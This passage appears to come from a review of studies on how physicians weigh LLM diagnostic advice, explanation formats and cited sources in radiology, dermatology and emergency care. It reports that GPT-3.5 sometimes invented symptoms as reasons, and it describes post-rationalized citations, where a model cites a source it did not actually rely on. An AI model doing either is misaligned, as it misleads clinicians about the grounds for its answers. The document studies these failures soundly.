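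Nobody established which diagnoses were right, so the extra agreement may or may not have been an improvement. Umerenkov and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 only for reasons in favour of a diagnosis, and it sometimes invented a symptom as a reason. Doctors often missed such mistakes. Among 388 explanations of diagnoses that all three doctors accepted, at least one doctor reported an error in 115, but two or more did so in only 20. When the researchers reviewed the cases in detail, they found that many of the errors reported by only one doctor were real.

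*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heat maps, the loss was 9.1 points, and chance could easily explain the difference. The maps exposed the model's mistake by highlighting irrelevant parts of the image, but most clinicians seem not to have used this clue.

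*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with text explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw a quarter of the suggestions without an explanation, a quarter with a heat map, a quarter with a short text and a quarter with both.

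Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with text and a heat map together. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. Participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a comparatively accurate text explanation than when it came with no explanation. A wrong suggestion can have a comparatively accurate explanation because the text can describe a shadow in the lung correctly but attribute it to the wrong disease.

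Participants still liked text best, so clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. Participants thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier had made both sets of suggestions.

### Three formats for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each in late 2025. Each case came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge and had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

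The researchers randomly assigned 24 of the radiologists to work without an LLM. The others saw one of three kinds of output, which GPT-4 had produced in advance from the text and images:

- a short answer, with one diagnosis and little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, with five diagnoses in order of likelihood and a few sentences on each
- a chain-of-thought explanation, with step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

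One published case shows how the formats differ. A 59-year-old woman has a painful, inflamed right eye that has been blind for several years. Scans show a mass in the eye socket and tumours in the liver, lymph nodes and spine. The correct diagnosis is uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented layer of the eye. The short answer was metastatic cancer that had probably started in the eye, possibly as a melanoma. The chain-of-thought explanation gave metastatic melanoma of the eye, supported by six groups of findings. The differential listed metastatic carcinoma first, then orbital lymphoma and three others, but did not include melanoma.

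The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets. Some entries are ranges because the paper gives separate figures for how often radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis when the explanation was factually correct and when it was incorrect.

| | Short answer | Differential | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | 65% (80% among five) | 80% |
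| Gain over control group, in points | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Radiologists' accuracy, estimated | 65% to 73% | 63% to 70% | 73% to 80% |
| Adopted GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Adopted GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

The accuracy estimates follow from other figures in the paper. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases, and radiologists in the chain-of-thought group adopted at least 91% of its right diagnoses, so they were right at least 73% of the time. Their accuracy must have been below 80%, because Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group. Subtracting their gain over the control group puts the control group's accuracy between 60% and 68%, and the other two estimates follow from that.

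Radiologists with chain-of-thought explanations scored 7.2 points higher than those with the short answer (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than those with the differential (3.2 to 16.3). After adjusting for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the researchers still found a clear gain over the control group, but they report that the advantages over the other two formats were no longer significant. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so a few unusually good radiologists could have shifted the results.

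### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step (chain-of-thought) reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors. Their data support this only when the reasoning is compared with a differential diagnosis. Radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses with the reasoning than with a short answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, they adopted its diagnosis about 30% of the time with a chain-of-thought explanation of nearly 190 words, and 25% to 31% of the time with a short answer of about 60 words.

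The advantage of the full reasoning over the short answer must therefore come mainly from the cases where GPT-4 was right. Radiologists adopted slightly more of its right diagnoses when they could read the full reasoning. GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, because asking a model to reason step by step can change its answer. One extra right answer among 20 cases could raise a group's accuracy by 4 or 5 points at most, which would be a large part of the 7.2-point advantage.

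The same problem affects the comparison with the differential, whose first diagnosis was right in only 13 cases. GPT-4 was also wrong on different cases in each format (four with chain-of-thought explanations, five with short answers and seven with differentials). If one of the seven wrong diagnoses was especially convincing, radiologists in the differential group would have accepted wrong diagnoses more often even if the format had no effect. After adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the researchers still found that radiologists had 2.8 times the odds of a right diagnosis with chain-of-thought explanations as with differentials. But that adjustment doesn't account for some wrong diagnoses being more convincing than others.

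They also analyzed separately the cases where the advice was equally correct in all three formats. Accuracy on these was 78% in the control group, 90% with the short answer, 96% with the differential and 94% with the chain-of-thought explanation. The percentages imply that only eight cases remained, and accuracy this high suggests that GPT-4 was right on all or nearly all of them. A differential therefore seems to work as well as a chain-of-thought explanation when the advice is right, but the analysis provides almost no evidence about which format helps radiologists catch errors.

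The radiologists may not have checked the reasoning closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, those in the chain-of-thought group adopted it 91% of the time if the explanation was factually correct and 94% of the time if it contained errors. In the melanoma case, for example, the explanation listed the removal of the eye under "Pathological Confirmation", although the case text gave no laboratory result. A radiologist who already recognises the disease can ignore such an error. The researchers did not record the radiologists' own diagnoses before showing them the output, so those who adopted a right diagnosis may already have thought of it.

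### Why a differential might encourage acceptance

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the differential group had a high rate of wrong acceptance because a list of five diagnoses gives an illusion of completeness. They cite a 1978 study of fault trees, diagrams that set out the possible causes of a failure, in which people were poor at noticing missing branches. A radiologist who reads five named diseases may likewise stop looking for a sixth. LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that the danger is greatest in rare or complex cases. Length cannot account for the high rate, since the chain-of-thought explanations were almost as long.

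The format is also familiar. A physician who receives a differential from a careful colleague can assume that the colleague has considered the serious alternatives. GPT-4's list for the woman with the painful eye seems to show the same care. According to the list, lymphoma would not usually spread so widely, inflammation would not account for the liver tumours, and sarcoidosis fits the findings in the bones poorly. These reasons make metastatic carcinoma look like the best of the serious candidates, but the list omits the strongest alternative. It also omits the years of blindness, which suggest that the disease began in the eye.

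An illusion of completeness cannot be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, the second was right. Radiologists who erred in those three cases had the correct diagnosis on their list, so the ranking may have misled them more than any omission. The paper's discussion section describes the lists as lacking explicit reasoning for each diagnosis, but the published example gives reasons for all five. Reasons against the alternatives may be what makes a wrong first choice persuasive.

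To separate these effects, researchers could give radiologists the same five diagnoses ranked, unranked, or ranked without reasons. They could also ask each radiologist for more than one diagnosis. AMIE's suggestions helped most by getting the right disease onto a physician's list, and a single answer would show little of that benefit.

### Better rationales and more expert readers

Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital studied the quality of rationales instead of their format. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes their study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest-imaging cases, first without help and then with one of two models. GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o received the images themselves and was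 right in 27%. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the researchers assigned the models at random, and readers chose from a set of possible diagnoses.

Higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). Greater expertise (0.54) and greater confidence in their own judgement (0.80) both lowered readers' odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. The lower ratio for expertise may not mean that it protects more than confidence, because the two may be measured on different scales. If expertise divides readers into two groups while confidence is a rating with several levels, three steps up in confidence would lower the odds about as much as being an expert.

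The researchers also did not assign the quality of the rationales at random. A model can write a better case for a wrong diagnosis when that diagnosis closely resembles the right one, and readers would be more likely to accept such a diagnosis even without a rationale. Some of the 1.71 may therefore reflect how plausible the wrong diagnoses were. A better test would pair the same wrong diagnosis with a strong rationale for some readers and a weak one for others.

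In an earlier study by Song's group, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in May 2026, the readers wrote the descriptions that the model used. According to Omnicuris, a medical education site, five thoracic radiologists and five residents diagnosed 93 cases, then saw Gemini 3.0 Pro's output based on their own descriptions. Residents' accuracy rose from 56.8% to 65.2%, while the radiologists' did not change significantly. Gemini was right in 67.3% of cases when it used radiologists' descriptions and 60.4% when it used residents'. With Gemini's output, residents were more accurate than they had been alone and more accurate than Gemini was using their descriptions, though some of their gain may have come from looking at each case a second time.

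Expertise matters both in describing the image and in judging the model's reply. Description also mattered in an experiment where twelve readers described 40 brain MRI scans; AuntMinnie reports that the models' accuracy closely followed the quality of the descriptions. Inexperienced readers may not notice when their own description is wrong. If a resident mistakes a cavity for a solid nodule, the model will reason about a solid nodule and its rationale will match the resident's notes, so the resident would have to go back to the image to find the mistake.

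### A mistake the image reveals and one it does not

Whether checking a rationale works depends on where the mistake is. In one case from Kayser and colleagues, the model wrongly suggested atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. The radiologists had rated its explanations as poor, and participants were more accurate with them than with the suggestion alone. Suppose the explanation had been "the left lower lung has collapsed and pulled the left side of the diaphragm above the right" (the wording is invented). A collapsed lung takes up less space, so the diaphragm often rises on that side. If the X-ray shows the left side slightly below the right, where it normally is, the reader can see within seconds that the stated reason is false.

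In a harder case from Song's *Radiology* study, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in the front of her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, an aggressive soft-tissue cancer, but she had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, a usually less aggressive growth from the lining around the lungs. The model's rationale described a well-defined nodule that spanned the pleura and the space between the ribs and took up contrast dye strongly but unevenly. The rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the model's diagnosis.

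A reader who compared that description with the scan would probably have found it accurate. Both tumours can look like this, and pathologists usually tell them apart by testing a tissue sample. Checking each statement would therefore have made the wrong diagnosis seem better supported. It would have been useful to warn the reader that these findings do not distinguish between the two tumours and that the patient needs a biopsy. A differential that listed both tumours could have prompted the reader to realise this, even though this format did worst in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues.

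Radiologists can catch the false statement about the diaphragm mainly by looking carefully at the image. In the tumour case, they have to know which other diseases look the same on a scan. This knowledge is probably much of what protects experts from persuasive rationales, but even a specialist who knows both tumours cannot tell from the scan which one it is. More reasoning from the model helps radiologists catch errors like the one about the diaphragm, because each added statement about the image gives them something to check. In cases like the tumour, it may only add true statements that fit the wrong disease.

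Good rationales can also help readers correct a wrong diagnosis. In another of Song's cases, a man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. The model identified it and pointed out fast-growing cavities and a ring-shaped pattern on the scans called the reverse halo sign. Three of the five readers had first chosen something else, but all five chose mucormycosis after reading the output. Readers could check these reasons, which were also fairly specific to the disease.

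### How the results fit together

The table compares the effects of explanations in these studies.

| Study and comparison | Readers | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues: text against heat maps | Doctors and students, not radiologists | More accurate with text if the explanation was poor | Less accurate with text |
| Spitzer and colleagues: chain of thought against short answer | Radiologists | Adopted slightly more of its diagnoses | No clear difference |
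| Spitzer and colleagues: differential against short answer | Radiologists | Adopted slightly fewer | Adopted far more |
| Song and colleagues: better against poorer rationales | Experts and less expert readers | Rejected fewer suggestions | Accepted more |

Chain-of-thought explanations worked best of these, because they increased acceptance of right answers without increasing acceptance of wrong ones. This may be because of the radiologists' expertise. They averaged 13.6 years in medicine, and most of the cases needed only knowledge from a standard radiology textbook. The participants in *Fool Me Once?* knew less about X-rays and could more easily take a fluent description as evidence. They also only had to say whether they agreed with a diagnosis, while Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had to type one. Just having to agree or disagree may make it easier to go along with the model.

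If an explanation makes readers accept more suggestions, both right and wrong, the model's error rate determines whether it does more good than harm. Suppose readers reject 20% of right suggestions and accept 40% of wrong ones, and that the odds ratios from Song's study describe a one-step improvement in rationale quality. Rejections of right suggestions would fall from 20% to 16.5%, and acceptance of wrong suggestions would rise from 40% to 53%. The effects per 100 suggestions would be as follows.

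| Model's accuracy | Right suggestions no longer rejected | Additional wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 76% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 27% | 0.9 | 9.7 |

On these assumptions, better rationales help on balance only when the model is right more than about 79% of the time. The threshold would be lower in practice, because some readers who reject a wrong suggestion choose another wrong diagnosis. It would also vary with expertise, since experts accept fewer wrong suggestions to begin with. Because the benefit depends on the model's accuracy, a hospital cannot judge a style of explanation separately from the model that produces it.

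*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of expertise more directly by giving AI assistance to 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in a study of skin disease. Explanations from an LLM made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, while the physicians resisted the wrong advice much better. Columbia DBMI reports that lay people improved by about 13% when the advice was right, the largest gain from any type of explanation, and that clinical training did not completely remove the harmful effect.

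Although the physicians showed better resistance, they did best when they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, without heat maps, similar images or written reasons, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. In radiology, the detailed explanation worked best. The difference may be that a rash is visible at a glance, so a sentence about its colour or border adds little that a physician has not already seen. The radiology cases combined scans with a patient's history, so an explanation could draw attention to a connection that the reader had missed.

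## What citations do to physicians' judgement of an answer

Radiologists could check some of GPT-4's statements against the scan, but many medical claims have to be looked up. Retrieval-augmented systems can help by citing documents with their answers. More than 950,000 US clinicians asked one such system, OpenEvidence, 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article about a study in *JAMA*. Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a similar system for dermatology, and tested how its citations affected physicians' decisions.

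### How CORA finds its sources

CORA's library contains 72 European guidelines, a standard dermatology textbook and nearly 8,000 case reports, all divided into passages. For each question, it goes through these steps:

1. An LLM decides which parts of the library to search and whether to split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. A search program retrieves the 50 passages closest in meaning to the query.
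3. The LLM judges whether the passages contain enough information to answer. If not, it names what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds.
4. Another program ranks everything found and gives the best ten passages to a second LLM, which has to answer from them alone and list the ones it used.

The second LLM in the physician study, Llama-4 Scout, returned only the letter of a multiple-choice option and its list of sources. Physicians therefore saw an answer and evidence for it, but no explanation written by the model.

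Chanda and colleagues used only the 45.5% of their original 4,855 questions for which the LLM had judged the passages sufficient. The results therefore apply to topics the library covers. Even on these questions, retrieval raised Llama-4 Scout's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, so the model could usually have answered correctly without sources. Retrieval helped more on open-ended questions from case reports published after the model's training, where accuracy rose from 51.3% to 62.2%.

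### The procedure

The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries. All but three had finished their specialty training, 20 of them at least ten years earlier. For each of 16 questions, participants first chose an option unaided. They then saw CORA's choice with up to five cited passages, rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that choice, and kept or changed their answer. Nobody told them whether CORA was right, and the invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

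The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text rather than its source's reputation. They also highlighted relevant sentences, using a model that was not shown which option CORA had chosen. A note above every rating reminded physicians to judge the support separately from whether they believed the answer. The researchers expected a session to last 20 to 30 minutes, which is less than two minutes per question.

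### More right answers, but fewer than CORA alone

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's advice. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. They accepted 64.3% of the correct advice they got when their first answer was wrong (relative AI reliance, or RAIR) and resisted 64.6% of the wrong advice they got when their first answer was right (relative self-reliance, or RSR).

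Chanda and colleagues note that the assisted physicians were no more accurate than CORA alone. Their published counts are enough to calculate the difference.

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

By this calculation, CORA alone was right in 644 decisions (87.5%), compared with 608 for the assisted physicians (82.6%). To beat CORA, physicians have to correct more of its wrong answers than they reject right ones. Here they avoided 31 of its errors (48 × 64.6%) but rejected 61 of its right answers (171 × 35.7%), a net loss of 30. They also got six decisions wrong that they and CORA had both got right at first, which the condition above assumes won't happen. These two losses make up the gap of 36.

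The physicians made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. If they had never given up a right answer, they would have been right in 631 decisions, 13 fewer than CORA. At their actual rate of resisting wrong advice, they would have needed a RAIR of about 86% to be right more often than CORA.

Chanda and colleagues nevertheless call giving up a right answer the more dangerous error. A wrong diagnosis is no better for the patient when the physician reached it unaided. But Schemmer and colleagues argue that AI advice leading someone to abandon a right answer is ethically different from a person failing at a case they could not have solved alone. A hospital could reasonably give more weight to abandoned right answers, as long as it recognises that making physicians warier would also prevent some of the 110 corrections.

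The two groups of researchers also use "appropriate reliance" differently. Chanda and colleagues plot RAIR against RSR and place the physicians in the quadrant for appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues, who devised the ratios, reserve the term for cases where a person working with the AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The physicians did not meet that standard. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), finds three main ways of measuring appropriate reliance and little research on whether they are valid across fields.

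Every physician answered twice, so some of the gain could have come from thinking again. The counts suggest this effect was small. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, no physician reached the right answer. If rethinking alone had produced many of the corrections, a few should have appeared here, although these questions were probably hard and CORA's wrong choice may have distracted the physicians. The study cannot separate the effect of CORA's answers from that of its citations, because physicians always saw both.

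### Perceived support as a guide

Physicians responded very differently to CORA's advice depending on whether they thought at least one passage supported it.

| | No passage judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Took right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

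When physicians saw no support, they nearly always kept a right answer but rejected most of the advice that would have corrected a wrong one. They accepted most of the good advice when they saw support, but also gave up 15 of 23 right answers. Chanda and colleagues call this pattern "grounding miscalibration", meaning that the support a reader sees does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct.

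The paper's other percentages make it possible to calculate how good a guide the ratings were. The next table covers all 736 decisions, including those where CORA and the physician agreed.

| | No passage judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 168 | 568 |
| Physician right at first | 58% | 75% |
| CORA right | 73% | 92% |
| Physician right at the end | 65% | 88% |

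The physicians' ratings were informative, because CORA was right more often when they saw support for its answer. But the physicians were also right less often on the questions where they saw none. Missing support therefore indicated a hard question as well as a doubtful answer, and CORA still did better than the physicians on those questions.

In 219 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. The physicians' final answers were right in 141 of these. They would have been right in 146 if they had followed CORA whenever a passage seemed to support its answer and otherwise kept their own, and in 171 if they had always followed CORA. Schemmer and colleagues point out that when nobody can detect an adviser's errors, the best policy is to follow whichever side is more accurate on average. Physicians could detect some of CORA's errors from its citations, but not reliably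 enough to make up for the correct advice they rejected.

Physicians saw support for CORA's answer in 46 of the 92 decisions where it was wrong (50%) and in 522 of the 644 where it was right (81%). An answer that seemed supported therefore had a 92% chance of being right, compared with 87.5% for CORA's answers overall. That increase is small, considering that the evidence more than doubled physicians' willingness to change a wrong answer.

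If an answer counts as supported whenever at least one cited passage seems to support it, longer lists of citations will also look better. Suppose each passage cited for a wrong answer has a 30% chance of looking supportive, independently of the others. Then 30% of wrong answers with one citation would seem supported, compared with 83% of those with five.

These calculations favour deference because CORA was much more accurate than the physicians on these questions. If the physicians had been right and CORA wrong in at least 95 decisions instead of 48, physicians would have beaten CORA with the same RAIR and RSR, leaving aside the six answers that both had right. That is more likely with a weaker model or on questions like the open-ended ones, where Llama-4 Scout was right only 62% of the time even with retrieval.

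### Why the citations may not have caused the change

The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. They asked physicians whether the citations supported the answer, and those who saw support may have differed from the rest in other ways. A physician whose first answer was a guess may be more likely to find support in a passage and to change their mind. Wrong options that closely resemble the right one may also be more tempting and easier to support, as with the rationales in Song's study.

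The ratings may partly reflect physicians' own opinions, although they were told to keep the two apart. By the same calculation from the published figures, physicians saw support for CORA's right answers 85% of the time when they chose the same option and 71% when they chose another. The gap may arise because easier questions have clearer sources, but people also tend to read sources more generously when they already agree with the answer.

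The RSR figures come from 25 decisions without perceived support and 23 with it, so one decision moves either figure by about 4 percentage points. The 95% intervals, 79% to 100% and 17% to 53% respectively, do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The true difference could still be much smaller or larger than 57 points. The intervals account for physicians giving more than one answer, but not for several physicians answering the same question. A few unusually persuasive passages could therefore explain many of the 15 lost answers.

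Multiple-choice questions add another difficulty because exam writers choose tempting wrong options, and textbooks often contain material relevant to them. In a clinic, the physician has to think of the alternatives, which may not include the right one. The scoring also relies on the exam's answer key being correct. If a newer guideline contradicts an old key, a citation could support an answer that counts as wrong, and even a few such questions would matter among 23 decisions.

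Most importantly, no group saw CORA's answers without citations. The fall from 92% to 35% is the difference between advice that seemed supported and advice that did not, so it does not show that citations made physicians easier to mislead. Perhaps physicians would have kept about 65% of their right answers with or without citations, and the citations only changed which ones they lost. Citations may even have helped overall, by making it easier to spot wrong answers that had no support.

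### Experiments that added or removed sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 participants difficult factual questions with prepared answers from an LLM, some right and some wrong. The answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Explanations made participants more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong answers.

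This result seems to conflict with the CORA study's, possibly because the two made different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared answers that had sources with answers that had none. Readers can catch a wrong answer when its sources plainly fail to support it, as CORA's physicians nearly always did when they saw no support. Adding sources could therefore reduce errors overall, even if wrong answers that seem well sourced are very hard to resist. Kim and colleagues' participants were not physicians answering questions in their own field, so the average benefit may not carry over to that setting.

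Sources can expose an error only if someone reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how much they trusted its answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant web pages or links taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address was enough to count as checking. CORA's physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, so a busy clinician might well check much less than they did.

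Clinicians also prefer systems that show their sources. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), thirty urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, which displays references and previews of the source text. UroBot scored 84% for how easily its sources could be verified, compared with 35% for ChatGPT, and the urologists trusted UroBot more. Its recommendations were also correct more often (73% against 50%), so the extra trust was partly deserved. But the study measured ratings and preferences, which do not show whether urologists would notice if UroBot cited a genuine guideline to support a wrong recommendation.

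### How a genuine source can seem to support a wrong answer

Invented references are the easiest kind of bad citation to detect, and retrieval largely prevents them. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 references from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the references supported the claims. Citing real sources that don't support the claims is a more common problem. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of the individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources it cited.

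A model can generate an answer first and then find a source that matches it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They point out that a citation can support a statement without being faithful, meaning that the model did not rely on the cited source to produce the statement. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated Wallat and colleagues' test on a small open model. They had the model answer a question from five passages, copied four consecutive words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked the question again.

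In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available. Citations switched in this way for about one claim in seven on two sets of Wikipedia questions, but for only 3% of claims on a set based on other web pages.

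Nobody has reported such a test on CORA. Llama-4 Scout could answer most of the exam questions without sources, so it may sometimes have chosen its option first and then listed passages that resembled it. This does little harm when the answer is right, because the passages can still be a good argument for it. A wrong answer, however, would come with the passages most likely to look supportive to a hurried reader.

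One sample question from the CORA study concerns two forms of rosacea, a condition that reddens the face. Suppose a woman has lasting redness across her cheeks and nose, flushes easily and has several pus-filled spots (these details are invented). She has papulopustular rosacea, the form with inflamed spots, but the system chooses erythematotelangiectatic rosacea, the form with redness and visible small blood vessels. It cites a textbook passage stating that this form causes flushing and lasting redness in the middle of the face.

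| What the physician checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes |
| Is it about the disease in the answer? | Yes |
| Does the patient have the findings it describes? | Yes |
| Do those findings count against the other form? | No, both forms cause redness and flushing |
| Does the passage account for her other findings? | No, it leaves out the spots |

The first three checks are quick, and the wrong answer passes all of them. For the fourth, the physician has to know the other form or look it up, and the cited passages may not describe it, because the model lists only those it used for its own choice. For the fifth, the physician has to go back to the patient's findings and look for what the passage omits. For treatment questions, the physician also has to check whether the source applies to this patient. A guideline may correctly recommend the antibiotic doxycycline for papulopustular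 rosacea, but physicians generally avoid it in pregnancy, and the warning may be in a different chapter. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument that accurate text from real documents can badly mislead patients.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems could warn users when a search found little, indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, and require an explicit check before anyone changes an answer. Their study gives some reason to doubt that a simple check would be enough. Physicians already had to rate every passage before changing their answers, and they still gave up most of their right answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. A more specific question might work better, such as whether the passage rules out the physician's first choice, which it did not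 in the rosacea case.

A dermatologist could answer that question from memory, but many users of these systems ask about subjects outside their specialty. *OpenEvidence* reports that such questions made up between 35% and 88% of those clinicians asked, depending on their specialty.

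## Use with real patients: emergency records and clinics

In early 2026, 17% of US physicians used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, according to the American Medical Association's survey of 1,692 physicians, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). 39% used it to summarize research and standards of care, up from 13%. The survey's headline figure for AI use is 81%, but this includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

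None of these figures covers LLMs alone. Some of the 17% may use software that reads scans, while a physician who asks a chatbot what could cause a rash with a fever might count that as a research summary. The survey report names no products, but OpenEvidence's 950,000 US users suggest that it is one of the main ones. Use for diagnosis will probably grow, since 45% of physicians who considered it relevant to their practice already used AI this way or expected to by the end of 2026. Training lags behind use, and 27% of physicians had received none from any source.

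These physicians use AI for patients whose facts nobody has selected and tidied beforehand, so results from vignettes may not carry over.

### Unedited emergency records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 76 randomly selected cases from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The tests used each patient's record as it stood at triage on arrival, after an emergency physician's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Adam Rodman, a senior investigator, says in *"Thinking" AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* that the team "didn't pre-process the data at all".

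OpenAI's o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending internists each listed up to five diagnoses at every stage. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and they could rarely tell. The table shows how many of the 76 lists included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
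|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| Admission | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

o1 had its largest lead at triage, when the record contains least. By admission it was only two cases ahead of the first physician, and the differences were no longer significant. The two physicians differed from each other by seven cases at that stage, so a different choice of physicians could easily have changed the result. They were also internists reading a screen. An emergency physician would have seen how ill the patient looked, which neither the internists nor o1 could do.

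No physician saw o1's list before answering, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether physicians would have used its correct suggestions or caught its errors.

Unedited records don't offer the advantage of a tidy summary, but clinicians still gathered the facts in them. o1 found the diagnosis in 11 more cases at admission than at triage because staff had by then questioned and examined the patients and ordered tests. The later notes may also have included the emergency physician's suspicions, which could have influenced both o1 and the internists.

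Emergency care also requires more than a correct list of diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often concern how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. Peter Brodeur says in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm.

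Brodeur and colleagues dropped the word "superhuman" from the preprint's title for the journal article, and they describe o1-preview's results on the 2024 trial's vignettes as comparable to the physicians'.

### Agreement in live care

A model can also gather some of the facts itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and Wulczyn, 2026), patients answered AMIE's questions before an urgent care appointment. The researchers took each patient's eventual diagnosis from the chart eight weeks later. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it in 90% of cases, and the first three entries included it in 75%. This shows that a model can take a useful history, at least from patients well enough to type their answers. But the patients could discuss AMIE's suggestions at the appointment, so some of the charted diagnoses may have come from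 AMIE.

*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, cites a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of visits and the top diagnosis on that list in 60.9%. They could see the list when they chose, so the review treats these figures as measures of agreement with the AI, not of accuracy.

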